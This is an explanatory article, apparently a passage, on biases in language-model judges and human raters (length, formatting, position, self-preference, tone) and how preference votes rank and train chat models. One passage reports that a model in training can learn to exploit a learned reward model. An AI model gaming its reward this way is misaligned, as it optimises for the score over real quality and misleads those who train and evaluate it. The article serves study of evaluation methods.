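# Systematic biases in language-model judges and human preference raters

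## How preference comparisons rank and train chat models

A chat model is a language model trained to answer people in conversation. Many requests, such as writing an apology email, have no single correct answer, so developers and researchers often judge replies by preference comparison. They show a rater two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. The rater may be a person, paid or unpaid (a human rater), or a second language model following written instructions (a language-model judge). Developers and researchers use large collections of these judgements to rank models on leaderboards and to train models to write the kind of reply that raters prefer.

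Human raters and language-model judges are both swayed by an answer's length, position on the page and formatting, as well as its quality. Language-model judges are also biased towards their own writing. These biases can affect the rankings and any model trained on the votes.

In a hypothetical example, an online shop gives its support assistant three requirements: ask for the order number, state the shop's 30-day return limit, and stay under 80 words. A customer writes that their boots don't fit. Reply A thanks the customer, sympathises, and lists the return steps in bullet points, but it is about 200 words long, gives the limit as 60 days, and never asks for the order number. Reply B reads, in full: "You can return the boots within 30 days. Please send me your order number and I'll start the return." Reply B meets all three requirements and Reply A meets none, but a rater who sees only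 the customer's message and the two replies doesn't know the requirements and could reasonably pick A.

### Collecting a comparison

Companies that use paid annotators give them a tool that shows pairs of replies and records their choices. NVIDIA's tool picks two models at random, hides their names and offers five options, from "strongly prefer A" through a tie to "strongly prefer B". Annotators can also mark both replies as bad or skip the pair.

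Public voters are unpaid and supply their own prompts. On Arena, a public voting site until recently called LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models, votes for one, and only then sees the names, as described in Arena's *How It Works*. Votes cast after the names appear don't count towards the official rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a variant in which the app occasionally interrupts an ordinary chat to ask the user to compare the current model with a randomly chosen opponent. The user can decline before seeing either reply. Otherwise, both replies stream side by side without model names, the user picks "left preferred", "right preferred", "both good" or "both bad", and the conversation continues from the winner. Arena has since adopted a similar approach. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records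 that on 12 May 2026 the site began counting votes from one-model chats that it had converted into comparisons. Those votes skew towards longer queries, harder prompts and coding, so the change altered what the leaderboard measures as well as the number of votes.

To use a language model as a judge, a developer writes a prompt containing the question, both replies and an instruction to name the better one, and a script reads the verdict. Each comparison takes only one model call, so developers use judges for much of the routine work, such as scoring a new version of a model overnight or labelling a hundred thousand pairs for training.

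An overall choice is easy to collect because the rater needs only the prompt and the two replies. To check the boots replies for correctness, someone would first have to write down the three requirements, then look up the returns policy, count the words and search each reply for the request. They would have to start again for every new kind of prompt, and visitors to a public site can type anything. NVIDIA similarly advises users of its tool to use human comparison where no ground truth exists and a metric where one does. For some tasks, checking correctness is easier than collecting a choice, because a program can compare a maths answer with the reference or run code against its tests without a rater.

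### From votes to a leaderboard

Raw win counts make a poor ranking, since some models face harder opponents than others. The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons that gives each chat model a single number, its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

where exp(x) is the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Equal strengths give one half. Suppose a is 1.1 and b is 0. Then exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, and A should win 1/1.33, or 75%, of its comparisons with B. Now add a model C with strength −1.1. B should beat C 75% of the time too. The gap between A and C is 2.2, which gives A a 90% chance against C even if no voter has ever seen the two together.

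That last step lets a site rank hundreds of models without comparing every pair many times. It assumes that a single number can describe each model's strength. If voters preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of strengths could reproduce the votes.

To find the strengths, a computer works back from the results. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the method as a logistic regression: the program assigns each model a strength, works out how probable the formula makes each actual vote, and adjusts the strengths until the votes as a whole come out as probable as possible. Scale AI counts a tie as half a win for each side. (Both groups also fit versions with extra terms for length and formatting.)

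Predictions depend only on the gaps between strengths. Adding 5 to every strength changes no prediction, so each leaderboard has to choose its own zero and units. Scale AI sets one model, Llama 4 Maverick, at 1,000 and multiplies the gaps by 400. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* likewise multiplies by 400 and adds 1,000, to put scores in the range of chess ratings, and calls the step "purely cosmetic". A score of 1,100 therefore means nothing on its own, and scores from different leaderboards can't be compared.

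As of 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first for text chat with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520. Dividing the seven-point gap by 400 and applying the formula above gives Carbon about 50.4 wins per hundred comparisons with Argon, or 51.0 using powers of ten instead of e, as chess ratings do. Either way, the two models are almost evenly matched. Each score also has a margin of error because the number of votes is finite, and Arena treats models within five points of each other as statistically indistinguishable. Scale AI accounts for this error by letting models share a rank. A model drops one place for each rival whose lead over it exceeds the margins of error. When Scale AI's leaderboard launched in September 2025, four models tied for third.

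A leaderboard score summarises how often a particular crowd preferred a model's replies to those of its rivals, on the prompts that crowd typed. On Scale AI's board, 88.6% of users had a college degree and the median age was 31. Coding made up 12.4% of the prompts and reasoning 4.0%. A different crowd with different prompts might well produce a different order. The score is also not a percentage of correct answers, so the shop could not use it to tell whether a model will state the right return limit.

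### From votes to training

Developers build a chat model in stages. They first pretrain it on a huge body of text, then use supervised fine-tuning to train it on example answers. Preference training traditionally comes next, and adjusts the model towards replies that comparisons favour. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the stages after pretraining, says that pretraining gives the model knowledge, fine-tuning gives it form, and "preference tuning gives it taste".

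The older route is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, outlines the version that Ouyang and colleagues introduced:

1. People compare or rank several replies to the same prompt.
2. Developers train a reward model on those judgements. This is a separate model that reads a prompt and a reply and returns a number.
3. The chat model writes fresh replies, and the reward model scores them.
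4. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the chat model's weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat many times.

Step 2 commonly uses the Bradley-Terry formula again, with a and b now standing for the scores of two replies instead of the strengths of two models. Training pushes the winner's score above the loser's. Once the reward model has learned from enough pairs, it can score replies that no person has read. Reinforcement learning depends on this because it needs far more judgments than people could supply.

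Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no reward model and no new replies during training. It adjusts the chat model directly on a fixed set of pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. It uses the model's own probabilities to score replies, so a reply scores highly if the model now assigns it a higher probability than it did at the start of training. DPO then uses the Bradley-Terry formula to push the preferred reply's score above the rejected one's. This method is simpler to run, but the pairs stay the same while the model changes. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) chose reinforcement learning in *Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe from Amazon, because they wanted the reward to act on their model's current replies.

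Their recipe gives a good idea of how preference training changes a model's benchmark scores. Preference training is the last of eight stages and uses an openly available reward model on 75,815 prompts. On Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark with a language-model judge, the win rate (the share of comparisons that a model's replies win against a stated opponent) rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The other benchmarks that the team monitored during this stage barely changed.

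Chang and colleagues put the stage last because a model in training can learn to exploit a learned reward, and a late, short stage limits its exposure to that reward. They also excluded instruction-following prompts from the stage because they found that the reward model "could not reliably assess complex constraint satisfaction". The shop's three requirements are constraints of roughly this kind, though simpler.

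### How widely developers use the votes in 2026

Public voting is used to rank models on a larger scale than ever. Arena's November text leaderboard drew on 9,241,799 votes for 427 models. Those models form about 91,000 possible pairs, so an even spread would give each pair only about 100 votes. Across all its leaderboards, which also cover code, search, documents, images and video, Arena counts more than 82 million votes and more than 10 million monthly users.

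On 30 July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which uses a reward model to score new chat models before people vote on them. Arena trained the reward model on millions of past votes, and for text it predicts human choices 8–10% more accurately than language-model judges such as GPT-5. In a test on models released after April 2026, the automatic scores ranked them almost exactly as live voting did, with a rank correlation above 0.98. This is strong evidence that the reward model has learned what voters choose, but it doesn't show that voters choose well. A reward model that matches voters this closely presumably reproduces their biases too.

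The site no longer relies only on votes to rank agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, also uses signals such as file downloads and retries, according to Arena.

Developers now rely less on preference comparisons to train models on tasks that a program can check. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on verifiable or rubric-graded rewards as a standard stage of training. A rubric is a written list of criteria that a judge marks one by one. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers often skip preference training entirely for reasoning and agent work. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers skipped it because a program could check the responses to every prompt in their training set. They saw no reason to add a reward model whose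 noise might swamp the signal.

Preference training survives in open-ended chat, though often with fewer people involved. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the developers of this open model used DPO. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of the pairs used a large model's reply as the preferred one and a much smaller model's reply as the rejected one, without anyone comparing the two. For another part of the data, GPT-4.1 picked the preferred and rejected replies. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes dropping the conventional reward model, which needs a lot of human annotation. Instead, the model being trained grades hard-to-verify work itself, using rubric-guided data and only a small set of human judgements.

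NVIDIA has kept RLHF but changed how it scores responses. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), it ran RLHF as a separate stage after training on checkable tasks. For the successor, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes newly collected preference data and a specialist chat model trained mainly by RLHF, with a reward that averages separate rubric scores instead of using one overall score. These recipes are all open and can't establish what closed laboratories do, but they do show that the two uses of votes, ranking and training, influence each other. NVIDIA copied the specialist's behaviour into the final model in two rounds, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* names "LMArena-style evaluations" as an example of what the second round was meant to improve.

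## When a preference counts as a bias

In the boots example, a rater who votes for the 200-word reply may have liked the sympathy, found the return steps useful, or clicked at random, so the vote alone doesn't show a bias towards long replies. To call the vote biased, a critic has to show what caused it and explain why that cause shouldn't count.

A rater is biased when a feature that the stated standard of quality does not count systematically affects the verdict. Random error is different. A tired annotator may pick different replies from the same pair on different days, and a language-model judge may do the same because it samples its words at random. These errors go in both directions and largely cancel out over many votes. A bias shifts verdicts in one direction, so Arena's nine million text votes narrow the margin of error on each score but do not remove any bias that the voters share.

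Whether a preference counts as a bias depends on the standard the rater was given as much as on the preference's effect. The shop wants replies under 80 words, so a rater who marks down Reply A for its length is applying the standard. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the same point about tone in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, where they say that a change of register may well alter a verdict on how a claim sounds but shouldn't alter one on whether the evidence supports it.

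Whether personal taste is a bias depends on the standard for judging. If raters are asked which reply they would rather read, one can vote for bullet points and another for prose without bias. Choosing a reply for its format would be biased if they were asked which reply was more accurate. A public site that only asks visitors to pick a winner leaves the standard to them, so anyone who calls those votes biased is applying a standard the voters were never given.

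Some features signal quality. Thorough replies, for example, tend to be longer, so a hurried rater who picks the longer one will often be right. The preference for length counts as a bias when the rater picks the longer reply even though the extra words add nothing.

### Three standards for calling a verdict biased

Researchers can compare a verdict with a known correct answer. A test in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) presents wrong answers to maths problems in a professional layout, with typeset equations and step headings, and the correct answers in plain text. A judge that picks the wrong answer has made a mistake, regardless of how good the layout is.

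This method needs an answer key, which an apology email doesn't have. It can also make a biased judge look good. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) took pairs of replies with one already labelled "better" and added an invented citation to one reply in each pair. They tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of a written explanation. With the citation on the worse reply, the typical model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81%. With the citation on the better reply, it fell to 41%. The models avoided the citation both times, but a tester who had added it only to worse replies would have recorded an improvement.

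Researchers can test for bias without an answer key by using a controlled pair, two replies that differ in only one feature. Any consistent preference must then come from that feature. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) uses a definition that fits this method, in which bias means that irrelevant cues systematically shift the verdict. The method fails when the rewriting also changes something relevant. Lukassen and colleagues used replies that a language model had rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, and many judges disfavored them. The original replies differed in clarity, though, and an angry rewrite may also be less clear, so some of those verdicts could be sound.

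The remaining standard is agreement with human raters. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats a bias as a mismatch between a judge's confidence and human preferences on an identifiable group of comparisons, such as those involving the judge's own model family. This standard makes sense if the judge's job is to predict what people will choose, but it can't detect a bias that people share. In the boots example, a judge that picked Reply A would pass if the human raters had picked it too.

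A judge can also agree with human raters on most comparisons without assessing what the replies say. Chen and colleagues built simple predictors that used only the surface form of two replies, and these reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons between chat replies. The human voters may still have had good reasons for their choices, since surface form and quality often go together.

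### Three hard cases

Preferring a more complete reply isn't a bias, even if that reply is longer, unless the standard sets a word limit. Verbosity bias is a preference for extra words that add no information. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested for the two preferences separately, using two sets of pairs. In the first, a model expanded short replies from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding new facts. In the second, a script cut full answers from an average of 485 words to about 182, stopping at the end of a sentence. A judge that only counted words would pick the longer reply in both sets, but one that read for content would pick it only when the shorter reply had lost something. All five judges chose the uncut answer at least 88% of the time, but only three leaned towards the padded replies.

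If the standard counts ease of reading, a reply should get some credit for a list that helps the reader, and only a preference beyond that credit is formatting bias. Soumik tried to estimate the credit by showing two people 30 replies, each with and without markdown (markup for headings, lists and bold text), and asking which version they would rather read and use. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73–97% of the time.

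That gap suggests a bias in the four judges, but the human evidence is weak. Soumik was one of the two annotators, and the pair agreed on only 53% of the replies. A third annotator had clicked "Response 1" thirty times in a row, and Soumik left those votes out. The judges also favored markdown most on technical questions and least on creative writing, as we would expect if they were responding partly to a real advantage. A numbered derivation is probably easier to follow than the same derivation in a paragraph.

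A strong model should often prefer its own replies, because they are often better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Judges Matters* that a common measure of same-family preference had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of the family's replies, so it mostly measured quality. Their corrected measure keeps the replies fixed and changes the judge. Suppose a Llama judge picks Llama's replies in 60% of comparisons, and judges from other families pick those same replies in 55%. The 55% is a rough guide to quality, and only the other five points can count as self-preference. All four model families they tested showed such a gap, from 3.4 to 8.4 points. A judge might conceivably have noticed merits that the others missed, but the effect remained when they used a human consensus as the guide to quality.

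### Why a correlation in collected votes is not enough

Suppose a site collects 100 votes, each on a pair of replies of different lengths, and the longer reply wins 70. In 60 of the pairs, the longer reply answers a part of the question that the shorter one misses, and it wins 50 of those. In the other 40, the replies are equally good, and the votes split 20–20. Longer replies won more often overall, but length made no difference when the replies were equally good.

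*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of replies from a dataset for training reward models. When only one reply used a list or similar structure, human annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. They may have liked lists, or the better replies may have tended to contain them.

To find out what raters were responding to, Bharadwaj and colleagues built controlled pairs of replies for five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs per feature and ran reward models on the same pairs. The reward models tended to choose the reply with more of the feature (average correlation +0.36), while people tended slightly to choose the other reply (−0.12). These correlations are more informative than those from uncontrolled replies because the researchers created the difference within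 each pair. The exception was lists, on which people and reward models mostly agreed.

A correlation near zero doesn't show that a bias is absent. If a judge favors padding but the longer replies in a dataset are less accurate, the two effects can cancel, leaving little correlation between length and score.

### The difficulty of changing one feature alone

Ideally a researcher would score the same reply twice, with and without the feature. If R(x, y) is the score that a reward model gives reply y to prompt x, the causal effect of the feature is

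effect = average of [R(x, y with the feature) − R(x, y without the feature)]

with everything else about y unchanged. In practice, researchers ask a language model to do the rewriting, and it tends to change other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected spelling mistakes, whatever they had asked it to change. Their remedy is to rewrite twice:

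1. Take a reply that has the feature and ask the model to remove it.
2. Ask the model to put the feature back into that rewrite.
3. Score the two rewrites and subtract.

Both texts have now been through the rewriter, so both have correct spelling, and its effect drops out.

Reber and colleagues tested this on a feature that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. A rewrite that started with a consonant scored −5.6, because rewriting had also removed the typos. A second rewrite, which started with a vowel again, also scored −5.6. Subtracting the first rewrite's score from the original's gives −2.0, as if starting with a vowel lowered the score, but the difference between the two rewrites is zero. Across the whole experiment, the estimate from comparing two rewrites stayed near zero however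 many typos they added, while the simpler estimates moved away from zero.

For reward models from 2024, comparing the average scores of long and short replies gave a much larger estimate of the effect of length than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the length bias reported for such models may be mainly an artefact of comparing averages.

Double rewriting relies on two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must be the same in both directions, and they must add the same amount to the score whether or not the feature is present. The first assumption may well fail for length. A model that lengthens a reply may add a fact, and one that shortens it may drop a fact, so the side effects are opposite and don't cancel. There is also no objective test of whether a rewrite changed only what it should, so someone has to read the results and decide.

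A verdict may also change simply because the wording did. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model they tested changed its answer in 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%, so the first figure alone doesn't show a gender bias. They recommend comparing each edit with a harmless paraphrase that alters a similar amount of text. When they applied this method to an earlier study of patient gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The method still detected a gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

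Lukassen and colleagues used a similar control, a note calling an assistant a software engineer. A note giving the assistant an identity such as "refugee" changed no more of the typed decision models' verdicts than the control did.

### The bias score

Soumik sums up the verdicts on controlled pairs in a single number, the bias score:

b = share of verdicts for the reply with the feature − share for the reply without it

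The score runs from −1 to +1. Suppose a judge sees 50 pairs with the same content in markdown and in plain prose. It picks the markdown 30 times and the prose 10 times, and calls the other 10 ties. The score is 30/50 − 10/50, or +0.4. With enough pairs, a judge that picked at random would score about zero, so the score can distinguish a consistent preference from random error.

With only fifty pairs, a judge that had no preference and never called a tie would score between about −0.28 and +0.28 by chance in 95% of tests. Soumik reports Claude Sonnet 4's length score of −0.12 as a preference for concise replies, but unless the judge called a lot of ties, this could easily be chance.

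Opposite preferences can also offset each other in an average. GPT-4o's formatting score was only slightly positive overall because it favoured markdown for factual questions and prose for creative writing.

A bias score of zero doesn't make a judge good, because a judge that always answered "tie" would score zero on every feature. Chen and colleagues therefore measure both whether a judge keeps its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality alone and whether it changes its verdict when an edit alters that quality. They edited scientific claims and asked seven judges whether each claim went beyond its evidence. Wording barely biased the judges, which kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but they changed their verdicts after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them.

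### Two audits from 2026

Soumik's audit, published in April 2026, is built around 375 controlled pairs.

| Number of pairs | How the two replies differ | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | One is a longer version with no new facts | Tie |
| 25 | One is a cut-down version of the other | The full reply |
| 50 | They are identical | Tie |
| 100 | Same content in markdown and in prose, with each pair in both orders | Tie |
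| 150 | Two different models wrote them | Tie |

The five judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. To test ways of reducing bias, Soumik also ran them on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench and 200 from LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse reply has superficially attractive features.

Soumik ran the experiments between April and June 2025 with five judges that date from 2024 or 2025, and several newer generations have since replaced those models. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the length and formatting pairs and was also one of the judges. In 16 of the 50 length pairs, its "expansion" was shorter than the original, so the longer reply wasn't the padded one. The replies from different models may differ in quality, so it is doubtful that a judge should call a tie. Identical replies are also a weak test of position bias, a lean towards a reply because of where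 or when it appears, because a judge can easily recognise two identical texts and call a tie, yet still favour the first of two different replies when the choice is close.

The other audit was broader but less controlled. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 judges in March and April 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used the existing benchmarks MT-Bench (2,391 human-labelled comparisons), JudgeBench (350 items labelled for correctness) and RewardBench (2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected reply). They measured how well the judges agreed with the labels, how consistently most of the judges repeated their own verdicts, and how strongly position and length were associated with those verdicts.

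Norman and colleagues measured bias only on MT-Bench, in English, with one prompt template. They also switched off or limited the reasoning that some models normally do before answering. They measured verbosity bias by correlating length differences with verdicts, rather than by using controlled pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B show almost no verbosity bias by that measure but a clear one on Soumik's padded pairs. Soumik's result is the better evidence about padding, although it comes from far fewer verdicts.

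### Consistent verdicts can still be biased

Norman and colleagues measured test-retest reliability by giving judges the same pairs three to five times and scoring the agreement between runs, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Several judges scored above 0.95. A high score doesn't rule out bias, because a judge can repeat a biased verdict as reliably as a fair one.

A judge might compare 100 pairs of replies. In 80 of them one reply is clearly better, and the judge picks it. The other 20 are close, and the judge always picks whichever reply comes first. If it sees the same pairs again in the same order, it gives the same verdicts, so its test-retest reliability is perfect. If someone swaps the order of the replies, it changes its verdict on the 20 close pairs. Over both orders, the first reply wins 60% of the time, ten points more than it would without the bias.

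Qwen 3 8B's test-retest reliability on MT-Bench was 0.992, the highest in the audit, yet swapping the order of the replies changed 18.9% of its verdicts. Since it almost never changed a verdict when the order stayed the same, order clearly affected its judgments.

The size of this judge's lean is less certain. Norman and colleagues define position bias as how far the first reply's share of wins is from one half, and they report 0.192 for this judge. In the imaginary case, changing 20% of verdicts produced a bias of 0.10, and if a judge always names a winner, its bias can't exceed half the share of verdicts that change. The 0.192 may therefore partly reflect ties, which lower the first reply's share of wins even if the judge doesn't favour the second. It could also reflect a difference between the two sets of runs.

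In an October 2026 audit, Lukassen and colleagues separate inconsistency from bias by sending every original prompt twice. They take the share of verdicts that change when they add a cue and subtract the share that change when they repeat the prompt unaltered. If a cue changes 12 verdicts in 100 and repetition changes 5, the excess is 7. They count the excess as a bias only when they can be fairly confident that it is above 5 in 100.

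Six of the eight typed decision models gave the same verdict more than 99.7% of the time when asked again on one of the two datasets, yet all eight were biased by position and emotional tone. Inconsistency can also hide a bias. Another of the eight, Solar Decide, changed about one verdict in ten when asked again, which left seven of its twelve tests inconclusive.

The same audit included five conventional language-model judges from 2026, among them GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Position hardly affected their judgments, but emotional tone and invented citations still swayed them. All five penalized padding when it was added to the better reply, so the preference for padding that Soumik found in three older judges may not carry over to newer ones.

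The results for tone are harder to interpret because some emotional rewrites changed the verdict of almost every judge and others changed almost none. The judges may share a bias that only some replies trigger, or some of the rewrites may have made the reply worse. Lukassen and colleagues say human votes on these pairs would be needed to tell the two explanations apart, but they did not collect any.

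## Length and verbosity

A reply's length is the number of words or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) it contains. Rewarding a longer reply for completeness is usually fair, but rewarding it for verbosity is a bias. The 19-word reply about the boots would be more verbose if it added "That gives you plenty of time to post them", which is padding, or the return limit for sale items, which the customer didn't need to know.

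Unneeded information is harder to classify than padding, because someone first has to decide how much information the user needed. Most studies of length don't record this, so they can show that longer replies win but not whether those replies were better.

### Human votes

On Scale AI's Showdown leaderboard in September 2025, when one reply was 2,000 tokens longer than the other, the longer one won 67% of the time and the shorter one won 20%. The remaining 13% were presumably ties.

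A reply that is 2,000 tokens longer has roughly 1,500 more English words, and it has probably covered more ground. The replies were ordinary ones from different models, not controlled pairs, and Scale AI acknowledges that something it didn't measure could explain the preference for longer replies. Its users also tended to prefer replies that took longer to load, though the delay itself was probably not the reason.

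In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) examined 14 widely used preference datasets and found that the chosen replies were generally longer than the rejected ones. They attribute this to human labellers, but people didn't label all of the data. In one dataset, GPT-4 wrote the replies marked as better. In another, a reward model supplied the labels, and a third simply paired people's answers with ChatGPT's. The finding is therefore useful for understanding the data reward models learn from, but it is weaker evidence that people prefer longer replies.

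*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found no preference for length. Paid annotators compared 500 pairs of replies, with four annotators judging each pair. The preferred replies and the others both averaged 49.5 words. A separate group rated single replies from 1 to 7, and replies rated 7 were about as long as those rated 3.

The difference in reply length probably explains much of this conflict. Bansal and colleagues took all their replies from one small model, Alpaca-7B, with a limit of 128 tokens. The gap in the Showdown figures is more than 15 times that limit. Bansal and colleagues also told annotators to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, while Showdown users applied whatever standard they liked. They warn that their result doesn't show that people in general are indifferent to length.

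None of these three studies shows that people like padding. Bharadwaj and colleagues' controlled pairs are better evidence on this question. People slightly preferred the responses without the added feature, but that is an average across five features, only one of which was length.

### Early tests of language-model judges

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes an early controlled test of verbosity bias. The researchers took 23 replies that contained a numbered list, asked GPT-4 to rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list before the original, so that the new reply said everything in the list twice. A judge failed if it preferred the longer reply. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 failed more than 90% of the time, and GPT-4 failed less than 10% of the time. All the judges correctly called a tie when the two replies were identical, so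 that simpler check would have missed the problem.

Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) studied ordinary replies in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, because few real replies repeat a whole list. They generated 100 replies to each of three writing prompts, including one for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, and asked GPT-4 to compare them. GPT-4 almost always chose the longer reply when the lengths differed greatly, though they point out that the longer replies may have been better.

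They therefore compared judges with people on an existing set of human choices. GPT-4 usually agreed with people who had picked the longer reply and often disagreed with those who had picked the shorter one. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428 on a measure that is zero when a judge agrees with people equally often in both cases. The people in this dataset also tended to choose longer replies, so the score measures only how much more strongly the judges preferred them.

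### Two audits that disagree

The two 2026 audits tested five of the same judges and got very different results. Soumik's bias scores come from the 50 padded pairs, and a positive score means the judge preferred the longer reply. The last column gives the correlation Norman and colleagues found on MT-Bench between the difference in length and the judge's verdict.

| Judge | Bias score, basic prompt | Bias score, step-by-step prompt | Bias score, step-by-step prompt with criteria | Correlation on MT-Bench |
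|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 0.0035 |

The highest correlation among the 21 judges in Norman and colleagues' audit was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini. They conclude that people who validate judges no longer need to emphasize verbosity bias, at least when the judges compare two replies under standard instructions.

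With only 50 pairs, some of Soumik's scores could be due to chance. Under the basic prompt, only Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro show a clear length preference. GPT-4o was neutral with the basic prompt but leaned towards longer replies when told to reason step by step. The most detailed prompt also told judges to score completeness and depth of reasoning, which may have encouraged them to reward elaboration. Developers who change a judge's instructions should therefore measure its verbosity bias again.

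A Gemini model wrote both the padded and the shorter replies, so its authorship doesn't readily explain why the Gemini judges liked the padded ones. Llama also had the highest score. The authorship does make the result harder to generalise, because Gemini's elaborations may include helpful explanations even when they contain no new facts, and they may not resemble the padding that people or other models write. Soumik didn't ask people to vote on these pairs, so we can't tell how many of the longer versions were easier to understand.

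The choice of pairs explains some of the disagreement. Soumik's pairs are close calls by design, and a bias matters most when nothing else separates the replies. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested models that judge spoken replies and found that every judge favoured the longer reply in pairs that people had rated as ties. These pairs made up only about 20% of the data, and the judges' ranking of models still correlated above 0.9 with the human ranking.

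If 20% of MT-Bench comparisons are also close calls, and Llama favours the longer reply in them as strongly as it did in Soumik's test, its bias score over the whole benchmark would be about 0.2 × 0.44, or 0.09. That is much smaller than 0.44 but still far larger than the correlation of 0.0011 that Norman and colleagues report for Llama. For the overall figure to fall that low, the longer replies in the remaining comparisons would have to be worse by almost exactly the amount needed to cancel the bias.

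That would be a remarkable coincidence for one judge, let alone 21. It also fits poorly with *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which reports a strong correlation on MT-Bench between answer length and win rate, for both human raters and a GPT-4 judge. The two results may not conflict directly, because a correlation between models' average lengths and their win rates could be much stronger than one across single comparisons. Even if length had no effect, a sample of 2,391 comparisons would typically give a correlation about 0.02 away from zero. All 21 judges were closer to zero than that, but their results aren't independent because they saw the same pairs.

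One possible explanation is an error in combining the two display orders. A judge that always picks the longer reply would pick the first reply when the longer one is shown first, and the second when it is shown second. If the analysis recorded the winner's position but used the same length difference for both orders, the two results would cancel, and the correlation would be zero however strong the preference was. This is a guess, but Norman and colleagues plan to release their individual verdicts, which would settle it.

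For now, the controlled pairs are the better evidence, and they show that at least two widely used judges from 2024 and 2025 rewarded padding. Results from Lukassen and colleagues suggest that newer judges may not.

### Why longer replies win

Hu and colleagues explain the link between length and winning by splitting a reply's perceived quality into two parts:

quality = desirability + information mass

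Desirability is how acceptable the rater finds the reply, given its correctness, consistency and tone. It doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the reply, measured by conditional entropy, which is roughly how hard the text is to predict given the question. Repeating a paragraph adds very little information mass, because the second copy is easy to predict.

In one experiment, GPT-4 answered the same questions under different instructions, then compared each answer with an ordinary one. Pasting the same answer three times tripled its length but brought its win rate below 50%, so GPT-4 was not judging by length alone. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail did much worse than ordinary ones. Answers that covered all relevant aspects won 65.8% of the time, and concise answers won 16.0%.

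Making answers longer also stopped helping eventually. When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write to a word limit, its win rate against its ordinary answers rose from 20.7% at an average of 146 words to 71.2% at 708, then fell to 67.0% at 913. They suggest that very long answers become less consistent.

The equation is best read as a way to sort causes. It adds a probability to an entropy without specifying their relative weights, so it can't predict the winner of a particular comparison. Conditional entropy also doesn't distinguish information the user needs from information they don't.

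In one of their examples, the prompt asked whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 chose an answer that spent more than 500 words discussing context, tone and possible harm, while people chose a much shorter one. GPT-4 may well have been responding to the information in the longer answer, as the theory predicts, but it still rewarded material that the question didn't call for.

Hu and colleagues also scored concise, ordinary and detailed answers with ten reward models. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise answers the lowest. That could reflect fair credit for completeness, a bias toward length, or both. In any case, training a chat model on these scores would reward longer answers.

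### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

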